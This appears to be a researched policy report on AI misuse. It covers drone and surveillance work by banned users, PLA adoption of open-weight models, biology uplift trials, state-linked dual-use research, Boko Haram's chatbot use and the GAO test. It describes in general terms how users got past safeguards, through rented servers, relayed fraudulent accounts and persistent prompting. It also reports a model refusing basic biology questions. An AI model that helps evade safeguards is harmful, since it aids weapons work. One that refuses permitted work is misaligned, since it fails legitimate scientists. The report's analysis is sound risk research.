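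Each hit percentage in the table comes from 60 launches in only five trials, and launches within a trial used related versions of the same code, so the gap between the two Mythos models on the moving vehicle could easily be chance. Opus 5's lead is larger and appears in most of the drone tests, even though Anthropic treats its Mythos-class models as stronger. Restricting a company's most powerful general model therefore wouldn't necessarily restrict the model that writes its best drone software.

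No engineers attempted the drone tasks without AI, so these capability tests don't show how much time a weapons programme would save. Anthropic regards the scores as a minimum, because the models had no internet access, ready-made software or human partner. But the simulated scenery was simpler than the real world, and real drones have to survive rough handling and faulty parts.

Anthropic competes with the makers of Chinese open-weight models, so it also has a commercial interest in warning about those models and arguing for protecting democracies' lead in computing power. Outsiders could repeat the two location tests fairly easily because the photographs and tweets come from public collections. The drone results are harder to check without Anthropic's simulator.

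### Why banning users has limits

Anthropic banned every account it could link to the six operations. The Russian drone team had already bypassed the company's geographic restrictions by connecting through rented servers, and its members could try again with new accounts.

The Yemeni cell had also built simulation tools that work offline and without Claude. The cell can keep testing designs with them, but they can't write code or explain a failed launch. The ban therefore probably slowed the cell down, unless its members moved to another model. Anthropic also has no access to the second model that the Chinese researcher kept on an internal network and had connected to the air-defence software. That model was presumably weaker than Claude for at least some of the work, since the researcher otherwise had little reason to show an American company a list of targets in Taiwan.

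Some people use Claude without an account of their own that Anthropic could ban. CNN reports that a person with suspected links to China's military used what they thought was Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, for surveillance work. The requests were actually going to Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026), Anthropic says Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests in ten days through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN.

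Bans don't affect users of open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that users can adapt and rename such models. It adds that removing the safeguards from the latest model by Zhipu, another Chinese developer, costs a few thousand dollars in computing. In September, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best Claude models at guiding drones, so Claude's refusal to help with weapons software still denied people useful help. The gap was smaller for locating people, so refusing that work denied them much less.

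Anthropic has since added filters to detect weapons development. They will miss some weapons work and block some legitimate work, because much of the software that keeps a weapon stable in the air would also suit a delivery drone.

### Open-weight models in China's armed forces

A military has good reasons to prefer models it can run itself. It can use them on a network with no internet connection, and no foreign company sees its questions.

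In June 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, described ChatBIT, a military question-answering tool they had built on Meta's open-weight Llama model. A procurement notice from that October covered Zhipu's GLM models for use on a military office network, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). In December, according to the threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025), a state-owned defence institute applied for a patent on training a military model with material from spies, intercepted signals and satellites. The company thinks the PLA has very likely used models from Meta, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba for intelligence work.

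*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of PLA requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024 and found that the PLA wanted AI for command, surveillance, cyber operations and targeting, among other uses. In 2025 the requests began to name DeepSeek, whose models are open-weight. Reuters (2025) saw a dozen tenders from that year that named DeepSeek and only one that named Alibaba's Qwen.

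Some of the requests were for combat-related systems. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe one for a DeepSeek-based system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles and another for propaganda and "psychological attack". A March 2025 notice was for a cyber range in which DeepSeek and other models would support "intelligent attack". More ordinary uses included translation, document writing and, in a later notice, medical records.

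By 2026 the PLA was less dependent on one supplier. IANS reports that in a January notice the PLA asked for servers that could support both Qwen and DeepSeek for a command system. In a May notice, the PLA required four model families, including Kimi and MiniMax, to work on an isolated military network, where it wanted to use them to develop software and AI agents.

Chinese military researchers also train small models on the outputs of larger American ones. Reuters' *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) draws on a review of more than 80 papers and patents. In one paper, members of a PLA intelligence and cyber unit had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise military source code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that ran entirely inside military networks. In another, from 2024, researchers shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could use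 it to navigate and choose targets after losing contact with its operator. China rejects American accusations of unauthorised model copying and says that US companies have used similar methods.

Some Chinese specialists doubt that the models are ready for combat. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites PLA researchers who think DeepSeek's R1 model is too large for small drones. The smaller V3 model would fit better, but it reasons less well and sometimes recommends targets too aggressively. Other evaluations report delays, poor reliability on disrupted networks and tests that were too small.

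Tenders are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what it has. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that their documents can't show how widely the PLA has adopted AI, and the House committees didn't identify a live operation that used DeepSeek. The PLA's procurement website posts about 25,000 notices a day, so these are also a tiny share of the total. Even a signed contract may not produce a working system. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company, won one of the largest PLA contracts that Jamestown Foundation found for DeepSeek-based tools. In February 2026 the PLA banned it from military procurement for a year because it had submitted falsified bids, according to *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026).

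## Biological weapons: trials with novices and state-linked research

In two studies published in February 2026, AI models from 2025 made novices much better at difficult biology questions, but only slightly better, if at all, at laboratory work. People who disagree about biological weapons often disagree about which study is the better guide to newer models. Neither study measured how much AI helps expert biologists. Anthropic has since described several scientists who used Claude for research that could also serve a weapons programme.

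Biological attacks have been rare, partly because they are hard to carry out. In the early 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks are not known to have killed anyone. If a lack of know-how is the main obstacle for such groups, an AI model that spreads know-how could remove it, and a single successful attack could be catastrophic.

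The head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, warned in October 2026 that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026). *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. This figure combines experts who see a danger now with those who expect one later, and it measures opinion, so it is only indirect evidence of uplift.

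### Novices, experts and state programmes

A novice would probably try to make an agent that scientists already understand, and would use AI as a teacher. A trained scientist or a state programme might try to create something new, such as a more contagious version of a virus, and would use AI more like a research assistant.

Novices far outnumber experts but start a long way from success. Experts may need only a little help, and some need none. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, and the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory.

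People with some university training in biology may have the most to gain from AI. According to the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), they may benefit more than novices because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. Experts are more likely to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting than new basic skills. If this is right, trials with complete novices miss a group that deserves at least as much attention.

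Experts also use AI tools other than chatbots, and a chatbot's refusals do not limit what they can do with those tools. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team announced it had designed a synthetic virus with a different kind of generative AI. Earlier that year, researchers from several universities had warned that developers often release specialised biological models without basic safety assessments.

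### RAND's 2024 planning study

The first prominent experiments tested whether chatbots helped people write plans. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams role-play attackers planning a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a chatbot. They found that the models of the time did not measurably change the risk.

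Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought the study was too limited to settle the matter. It had only 15 teams of three, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The teams also only had to plan an attack, not carry it out.

AI companies ran similar trials on their own models. Anthropic found notable uplift in trials of Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, which contributed to its decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) describe this history in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* and point out that some earlier uplift studies had only 8 to 10 participants.

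### Active Site's laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger trial in a real laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI blocked. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, all without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

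For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, using harmless substitutes, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The laboratory was fully equipped, but nobody taught them any biology or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Before the trial, the researchers used assumed success rates to decide how many people to recruit. They also asked specialists and experienced forecasters for predictions.

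| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Rate the researchers had assumed | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate the specialists and forecasters predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed the core task of growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Almost everyone failed, so the main result is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without it to 2.6 times that rate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people with AI had succeeded, the AI group would have had the higher success rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

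Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results of all five tasks. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Because they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it still counts against a very large effect.

AI seems to have helped people get further even when they didn't finish. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. In RAND's hacking trial, too, AI helped novices most with the early steps.

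The trial was easier than a real plot in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous project. But they had only eight weeks and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice, whereas a real attacker might spend years on the work and recruit a biologist.

In a commentary published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the trial's senior authors says the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The author also stresses that the trial directly tested only the danger from novices. The trial cost $1.9 million, and its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, which advised on the design but had no authority over it.

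### Novices on computer-based tasks

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked only on computers. Their participants attempted eight sets of difficult biology problems and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternated between working with and without AI. Another 47, with scientific or technical backgrounds and some programming experience, typically did one task each, either with or without AI.

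AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The researchers describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is the ratio of their odds of success, where odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The effect is still large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

On a virology troubleshooting test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and those without it scored 5.1%. Experts with internet access but no AI scored 22.2%, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and might have done better with more time. The AI models often scored higher on their own than the novices did using them, so the novices were evidently not getting the most out of them.

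The exception was a long virology task, where novices with AI scored slightly lower (53%) than novices without it (58%). Everyone in that task had received the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of AI's advantage, because nobody had to search the literature. If they are right, AI helps with some tasks mainly by finding the right source.

They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. That figure would include people who never met a refusal, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds that people can bypass the safeguards. It does suggest that the safeguards of 2025 rarely hindered people working on such questions.

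In some newer tests, AI agents work without a human. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three computer-based biology tasks, and every agent tested beat the median expert on all three. One task was to write instructions for a laboratory robot. In three real experiments, a robot following instructions from an OpenAI model assembled DNA. Robots could therefore replace some manual skill, but a novice would still need access to one and materials for it.

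### Why written and laboratory results diverge

Biologists write most test questions in technical language, and many have answers an examiner can check. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it accurately and recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests measure how useful a model is to someone who already knows the subject.

Text may also be a poor way to teach manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

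The models also gave bad advice. For one core task, participants had to choose the right ingredients from an inventory, entirely on a computer. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 participants with AI who requested ingredients asked for the right ones. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked the participants' notebooks and found that many had also requested wrong ingredients and then used them. Only 29 people used the right ingredients and method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded.

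The success rate for the manual part of that task could therefore be as high as 41%, compared with the 21% that the original figures imply. If all 60 participants had received correct advice and succeeded at the higher rate, about 25 would have completed the task, roughly twice as many as did. That estimate is probably too high, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more capable than the others. But it suggests that better advice could noticeably increase uplift even if participants' manual skills did not improve. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes.

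RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose scientists have argued for some time that inexperience is a weak defence, conducted the reanalysis jointly. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) estimate that people can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while expert judgement takes years. They believe the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

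The laboratory trial partly supports them. More than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which was better than the researchers had expected. But about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks, so learning one basic skill is evidently much easier than using several in succession. A person with more time might do better, but the trial can't show by how much.

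### Evidence on newer models

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and the computer-based study used models from the same period. Anthropic, for example, has since released Opus 5 and Fable 5, so both studies are poor guides to what a novice could do with AI in December 2026.

Written tests are more up to date but increasingly hard to interpret. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in these tests are no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. The UK AI Security Institute's results were more mixed, with EconoTimes reporting that models had improved on biology questions but still struggled to complete one genetic design task from start to finish.

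In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a small trial of its new model, Beam. In the trial, described in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), novices planned how to reconstruct a dangerous virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and nobody checked whether the plans would work in a laboratory. Because the trial compared Beam with Kimi K3, even a clear finding of no difference would not show whether both models help far more than a search engine. Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

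Laboratory trials can't easily keep up with new models. Four frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running, and AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. METR therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year, as a check on the written tests that companies use for each release. It also wants researchers to start designing trials that have experts as participants. These will be harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed way to measure success at creating something new.

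### Five cases of state-linked research

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five biological cases involving working scientists rather than novices. All five involved access from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services, and the company links most of the research to state or military institutions. It withholds the names of the countries, institutions and people.

In the first case, a safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The proposal appeared to come from civilian researchers, but the work was to take place at a military research institute. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude, and banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days. The platform's developer also arranged to send requests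 to other companies' more permissive models when Claude would refuse them.

The second case involved a researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about how bird flu adapts to mammals. The plans were at an early stage, but Anthropic thinks the research group probably had the virus. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models confined the researcher to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judges that these models provided limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study planning.

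In the third case, a reseller's customer used Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application for a state-associated laboratory in about an hour. The laboratory planned to study viruses from the same family as smallpox. Claude's filters didn't block the work because its stated aim was to weaken a virus, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. Drafting the application quickly would not shorten the experiments.

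The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. One researcher in a state-supported programme was looking for new painkillers and other medicines, using methods that could also produce harmful compounds. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to describe the toxins only vaguely in progress reports. Anthropic's filters let most of this work through because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons.

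Anthropic believes the cases show that researchers linked to "state actors of concern" routinely get around its controls to do dual-use work. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat, and writes of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm." The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the company's models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic did not claim.

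Intent is hard to establish because vaccine research and weapons research can look the same for a long time. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic cites Biopreparat, the secret Soviet weapons programme, where most of the thousands of researchers believed their work was basic or defensive. This is a good reason to take state-linked research seriously, but it can also make any virologist in a rival country look suspicious, because innocent behaviour no longer counts in their favour.

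Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The search covered only accounts that Anthropic could connect to such institutions, so it may have missed the most careful users.

The cases are fairly weak evidence of uplift. The scientists already had training, and some probably had laboratories and viruses, so much of the research would presumably have gone ahead without Claude. The cases are better evidence of demand, because scientists made some effort to reach American models, which suggests that they found these models more useful than the alternatives.

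### Precaution and its cost to science

People who favour strict safeguards argue that waiting for proof is dangerous when a single failure could kill millions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) warns that waiting for definitive evidence "may itself carry risks". Proof may also come too late. The laboratory trial took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and good safeguards take months to build, so a company that waited for an alarming result before building them would have none ready.

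Anthropic says tests of its 2025 models clearly showed that they couldn't meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It therefore put stronger restrictions on Fable 5, although it had no evidence that anyone had used its models to make a weapon.

Precaution matters more for open-weight models, because a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. A company that runs its model itself can tighten the safeguards if a later trial shows the model is dangerous, so a few months of extra risk may be tolerable.

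Sceptics reply that the evidence of real uplift is thin. The largest laboratory trial found no significant effect on its main outcome, and the clearest gains come from computer-based tests. MIT Technology Review's Japanese article *AIが生物兵器を生む日* ("The day AI gives rise to biological weapons", 2026) reports that quite a few scientists consider existing protections sufficient.

Restrictions also cause immediate problems, mostly for people doing legitimate work. *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (The News International, 2026) reports that Fable 5 refused even basic biology questions when Anthropic released it in June 2026. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two months later Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work in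 areas such as virology and toxicology. By the company's own later standard, most of the original blocks were unnecessary, though the cut doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistaken.

False alarms are hard to avoid because so few users are dangerous. Suppose 1 in 100,000 biology requests comes from someone planning an attack. A filter that catches every such request and wrongly blocks only 1% of the others would still block about 1,000 legitimate requests for each dangerous one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much it hinders scientists. They lose little if they can rephrase a question or use another model, but then an attacker can probably do the same. If scientists can't get around the filter, the delay could hold back research on vaccines and treatments.

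This objection seems stronger against broad filters than narrow ones, since few scientists need help with the most dangerous pathogens. Blocking basic questions hinders scientists much more and mostly withholds information that is already in textbooks.

Anthropic prefers to keep filters for the most dangerous content and give verified scientists wider access through trusted-user programmes. This could spare many researchers the false alarms, although students and people without a well-known employer might struggle to qualify. It would be less helpful for judging a user's intent. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls "a credible institutional context", and a scientist in a state weapons programme would probably have excellent credentials too. Anthropic already excludes whole countries, but this also shuts out the civilian scientists behind most of the efforts it found.

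Some specialists don't want companies to make these decisions alone. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told Bettelheim and Owens that the public needs to know someone is reviewing the most powerful American models for serious national security risks. In September 2026, such reviews still depended on voluntary consultation between AI companies and federal officials.

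## Terrorist groups and lone attackers

The most detailed account of an armed group using AI comes from Antonia Juelich's interviews with former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria. They said chatbots had helped the group make stronger explosives and plan raids better. Investigators have also found that several people who attacked alone or in small groups had used chatbots, but nobody has shown that any of those attacks would have failed without AI.

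### What former Boko Haram members described

Juelich conducted 57 interviews with 27 people in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to her December article, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). ADF, a magazine published by the US military's Africa Command, reports that the interviewees included mid-ranking commanders and technical experts, whose involvement ended in 2024.

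The interviewees came from both main factions, one aligned with Islamic State and the other its rival. The six chatbots they named were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Before an attack, the factions used these chatbots to plan, to identify captured military equipment and to fix or improve weapons. During operations they asked for tactical advice, and afterwards they asked what had gone wrong. One former member told Juelich that whenever people didn't clearly understand something, "they would ask the AI".

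HSToday reports that foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, came to the camps to teach selected commanders. Members of the Islamic State faction described repeated sessions between 2023 and 2025, including one with 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots. They passed questions up to commanders or to a specialist unit, which managed the accounts and paid subscriptions and sent back answers. This probably makes the group less dependent on any one member who knows how to use AI.

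Juelich's interviewees said they began using AI "years ago", and Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning* dates the start to 2023. By contrast, in June 2025 GNET (2025), a research network that studies extremism and technology, described African terrorist groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and cited a report that the Islamic State faction used it to edit videos and messages. Each description could be accurate about the uses it covers, because groups publish their propaganda but hide their planning.

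### How far the testimony can be checked

Juelich interviewed each person about twice on average, which gave her a chance to notice inconsistencies. Former members of the two rival factions also described similar arrangements, although they had learned about AI through different contacts. That makes it unlikely that one person invented the story. But former members may still exaggerate, perhaps to seem important or useful.

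Some of the dates are hard to reconcile. If the interviewees had all left by 2024, as ADF reports, they can only have heard about the 2025 training from others. They also named DeepSeek, which few people outside China had heard of before January 2025. Though small, these discrepancies are a reason to trust the accounts of the early years more than those of the later ones.

It is much harder to check whether AI made the group more effective. One former fighter recalled that the group had sent 200 fighters into battle and lost 60, and said it then learned from AI that 20 were sometimes enough. The group could have learned the same thing from losing 60 people. The foreign trainers could also have given tactical advice themselves. Juelich thinks knowledge of AI spreads through the same networks that have long spread drone skills and battlefield tactics. Separating the effects would require comparing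 the group with a similar one that had the trainers but not the chatbots.

Juelich doesn't claim that she measured uplift or that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. She also didn't test whether the group's methods for getting around safeguards still work on newer models.

Better evidence may exist. AI companies could search their records for accounts that match the interviewees' descriptions, and the Nigerian army may have captured some of the laptops. Matching even a few conversations to known attacks would confirm that the group used AI in them, but not that AI made the attacks deadlier.

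### GAO's covert test

In April 2026, investigators from the GAO, Congress's auditor, tested the four most used chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They randomly assigned each chatbot a scenario, either a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and ran each test once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

Two of the four chatbots produced plans for a vehicle bomb meant to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking electrical substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. All four suggested specific targets, and three suggested when to attack. The investigators bypassed the safeguards and obtained each plan in less than 12 hours. GAO hasn't said which chatbot produced which plan.

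To check the plans, the investigators visited sites and consulted experts, including the commander of a big-city bomb squad. In FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), GAO's Kevin Walsh says the experts confirmed that the bombs would explode and that the grid attacks would have an effect. But the plans also contained mistakes. Mascaro (2026) reports in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* that the investigators found misplaced roads in one case and high walls blocking the view of the targets in another. Someone carrying out the plans would have had to notice and solve these problems.

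The test shows that the safeguards on all four products could fail, but not how often. Four successes in four attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as about 40%. The investigators were also persistent, with one company counting more than 300 prompts. It told GAO that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections to something less harmful. None of those categories includes harmful answers, yet GAO says it got the information it wanted, so GAO and the company must have classified some answers differently.

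Unlike typical plotters, the GAO investigators were trained, worked for an agency that had already consulted experts, and had no reason to fear arrest. A frightened or impulsive person might give up when a chatbot suspends their account, but a determined attacker could keep trying for months, far longer than the hours GAO needed.

The information in the plans wasn't new, and GAO had no team working without AI for comparison, so its estimate of the time saved is uncertain. A large saving is still plausible because chatbots are good at collecting scattered information and adapting it to a particular place.

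Saving time could help an attacker avoid the police. According to *AI and Bomb Plots*, a technical report from the research institute GovAI, AI could make bomb plots more dangerous by making plotters either more skilled or harder to detect. Plotters who get help from a chatbot may not need to contact other people, who might be informants.

Suppose the police have a 5% chance of discovering a plot each week. They would discover 46% of plots that take 12 weeks, but only 19% of plots that take four. The real difference is probably smaller, because a plotter who reads alone at home attracts little attention. Police are more likely to notice when someone buys materials or looks for accomplices, and faster planning doesn't necessarily shorten those steps.

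All four companies said they had improved their products since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but said it couldn't verify GAO's findings and objected to the comparison between models. The objection to the comparison seems fair, since one attempt per chatbot, split between two scenarios, can't show which is safest. GAO withheld its prompts and the details of the plans so that nobody could reuse them, which makes the results hard for outsiders to check and partly explains why Anthropic couldn't verify them.

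### Attacks and plots since 2025

On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a serving US special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven other people suffered minor injuries. Police said Livelsberger had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given publicly available information and warned against harmful or illegal activity.

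AI probably didn't change the outcome much. Livelsberger had long military experience and other ways to find the same information, and the explosion didn't seriously hurt anyone else. A few hours earlier, the New Orleans attacker had killed far more people by driving a truck into a crowd.

The case in Palm Springs, California, is harder to judge. In May 2025 Guy Bartkus died when he detonated a car bomb outside a fertility clinic there, injuring four people. Federal prosecutors said records from an AI chat program showed he had researched how to make powerful explosions. They charged Daniel Park with supplying large amounts of a chemical for the bomb, and said the two men had carried out experiments together. Park died in custody the next month, so no court tested the allegations.

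If the prosecutors were right, Bartkus had a supplier and a partner, whose help would have mattered more than a chatbot's. But good advice might have contributed to the unusually powerful explosion. To determine whether the chatbot helped, investigators would need to compare its answers with the bomb he built and with what Park already knew.

In November 2025 a car bomb in Delhi killed more than ten people. Indian investigators reportedly said in a May 2026 charge sheet that the main accused had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about building an improvised rocket. This account comes from *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. The attacker used a car bomb, so the reported rocket research doesn't explain the deaths. It is also unclear what ChatGPT added to the YouTube videos.

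Authorities cited by ABC News say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings. A shooting requires much less technical knowledge than a bombing. In the April 2025 attack at Florida State University, which killed two people, the accused used a handgun that had belonged to his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy. The attack required access to the gun, but there is less reason to think it required a chatbot.

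The Canadian case raises the different question of whether AI could have helped prevent the attack. In June 2025, eight months before the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI banned the attacker's account. Its staff considered telling the police but decided that the conversations didn't meet the company's threshold for reporting. A report might have led the police to the attacker in time, though nobody can know whether they would have had grounds to act.

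More cases like these will appear even if AI makes no difference to terrorism. If half of all adults use chatbots, about half of attackers probably will too, just as most attackers now use search engines. A rising number of attackers who have used chatbots therefore isn't evidence that AI makes attackers more capable. It would be more worrying if attackers began to succeed at things that people with their background used to fail at, such as building complicated bombs alone.

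The known cases may also be unrepresentative. Police find chatbot histories after an attack or an arrest, so they learn little about people who gave up because a chatbot refused to help or talked them out of it. They would also miss anyone AI had helped to avoid detection.

### How much AI changes terrorism

In the CSIS brief, the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian predict that AI will mostly reinforce existing trends, such as online propaganda and attacks by individuals. They argue that terrorist groups are usually cautious about new technology because of what happens when it fails. A new type of bomb that doesn't explode, for example, wastes scarce money and may expose the people who made it. Familiar methods also work well enough. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for over 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade.

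Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to make a difference to terrorist groups' everyday work. A group can use it to translate propaganda, adapt messages to different audiences, run online scams and research targets. But attackers who use AI to plan still need money, trustworthy accomplices and the ability to stay calm, and many attacks fail for lack of these. Byman and Subrahmanian therefore predict "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", not a wave of sophisticated attacks.

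*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) adds that many groups have reason not to kill indiscriminately because they depend on local people for recruits, resources and legitimacy. This is one reason to doubt that many would attempt the mass-casualty biological attacks that worry biosecurity specialists. But Boko Haram has massacred villagers for years, and some of Juelich's interviewees were open to using mass-casualty weapons, although the group had so far used AI only for conventional ones.

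Byman and Subrahmanian think the most socially significant effect may be on radicalisation, because a chatbot can act as a recruiter or a sympathetic friend. An early example is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Chail had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion, which encouraged him. The chatbot may have strengthened his resolve, but it didn't give him the idea, since he had applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family before he created the companion.

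Juelich sees the threat as more urgent, arguing that governments and companies have underestimated terrorist use of AI and should stop treating it as "a hypothetical future risk". In her December article, she wrote that the US government was only "slowly waking up". She wants companies to test their safeguards against trained groups whose members share methods, switch accounts and keep trying, because a test with one inexperienced user wouldn't reveal how Boko Haram got its answers.

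The two positions overlap. In his editor's note to Juelich's article, Byman agreed that terrorists are turning to AI "for far more than propaganda". The CSIS brief also acknowledges that small improvements matter when a capable group already carries out many attacks. If such a group kills 1,000 people a year and AI makes its attacks 5% deadlier, 50 more people die each year, even without any new kind of attack.

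They differ on how quickly groups adopt the technology. Boko Haram's foreign trainers, specialist units and paid subscriptions suggest faster and more deliberate adoption than one would expect from a cautious organisation. But the group used commercial chatbots to improve familiar weapons and tactics, as Byman and Subrahmanian would predict. Unlike the missile cell in Yemen, it didn't write its own guidance software. Boko Haram is also only one group, and an unusually large and experienced one, so its behaviour is a poor guide to what a small cell in Europe would do.

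### Counterterrorism and privacy

AI also helps in the search for terrorists. Byman and Subrahmanian describe systems that transcribe and translate phone calls, analyse payments, search social media for recruiters and track vehicles in drone or satellite images. An agency that records far more calls than its linguists can listen to could use such systems to choose which ones they should hear.

The main difficulty, as with the filters on biology questions, is false alarms, because so few people are terrorists. A program that wrongly flags only 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's 100 million users would produce about 10,000 false alarms. That number might be acceptable if a trained reviewer reads a few messages and closes the case, but not if the police search each person's home.

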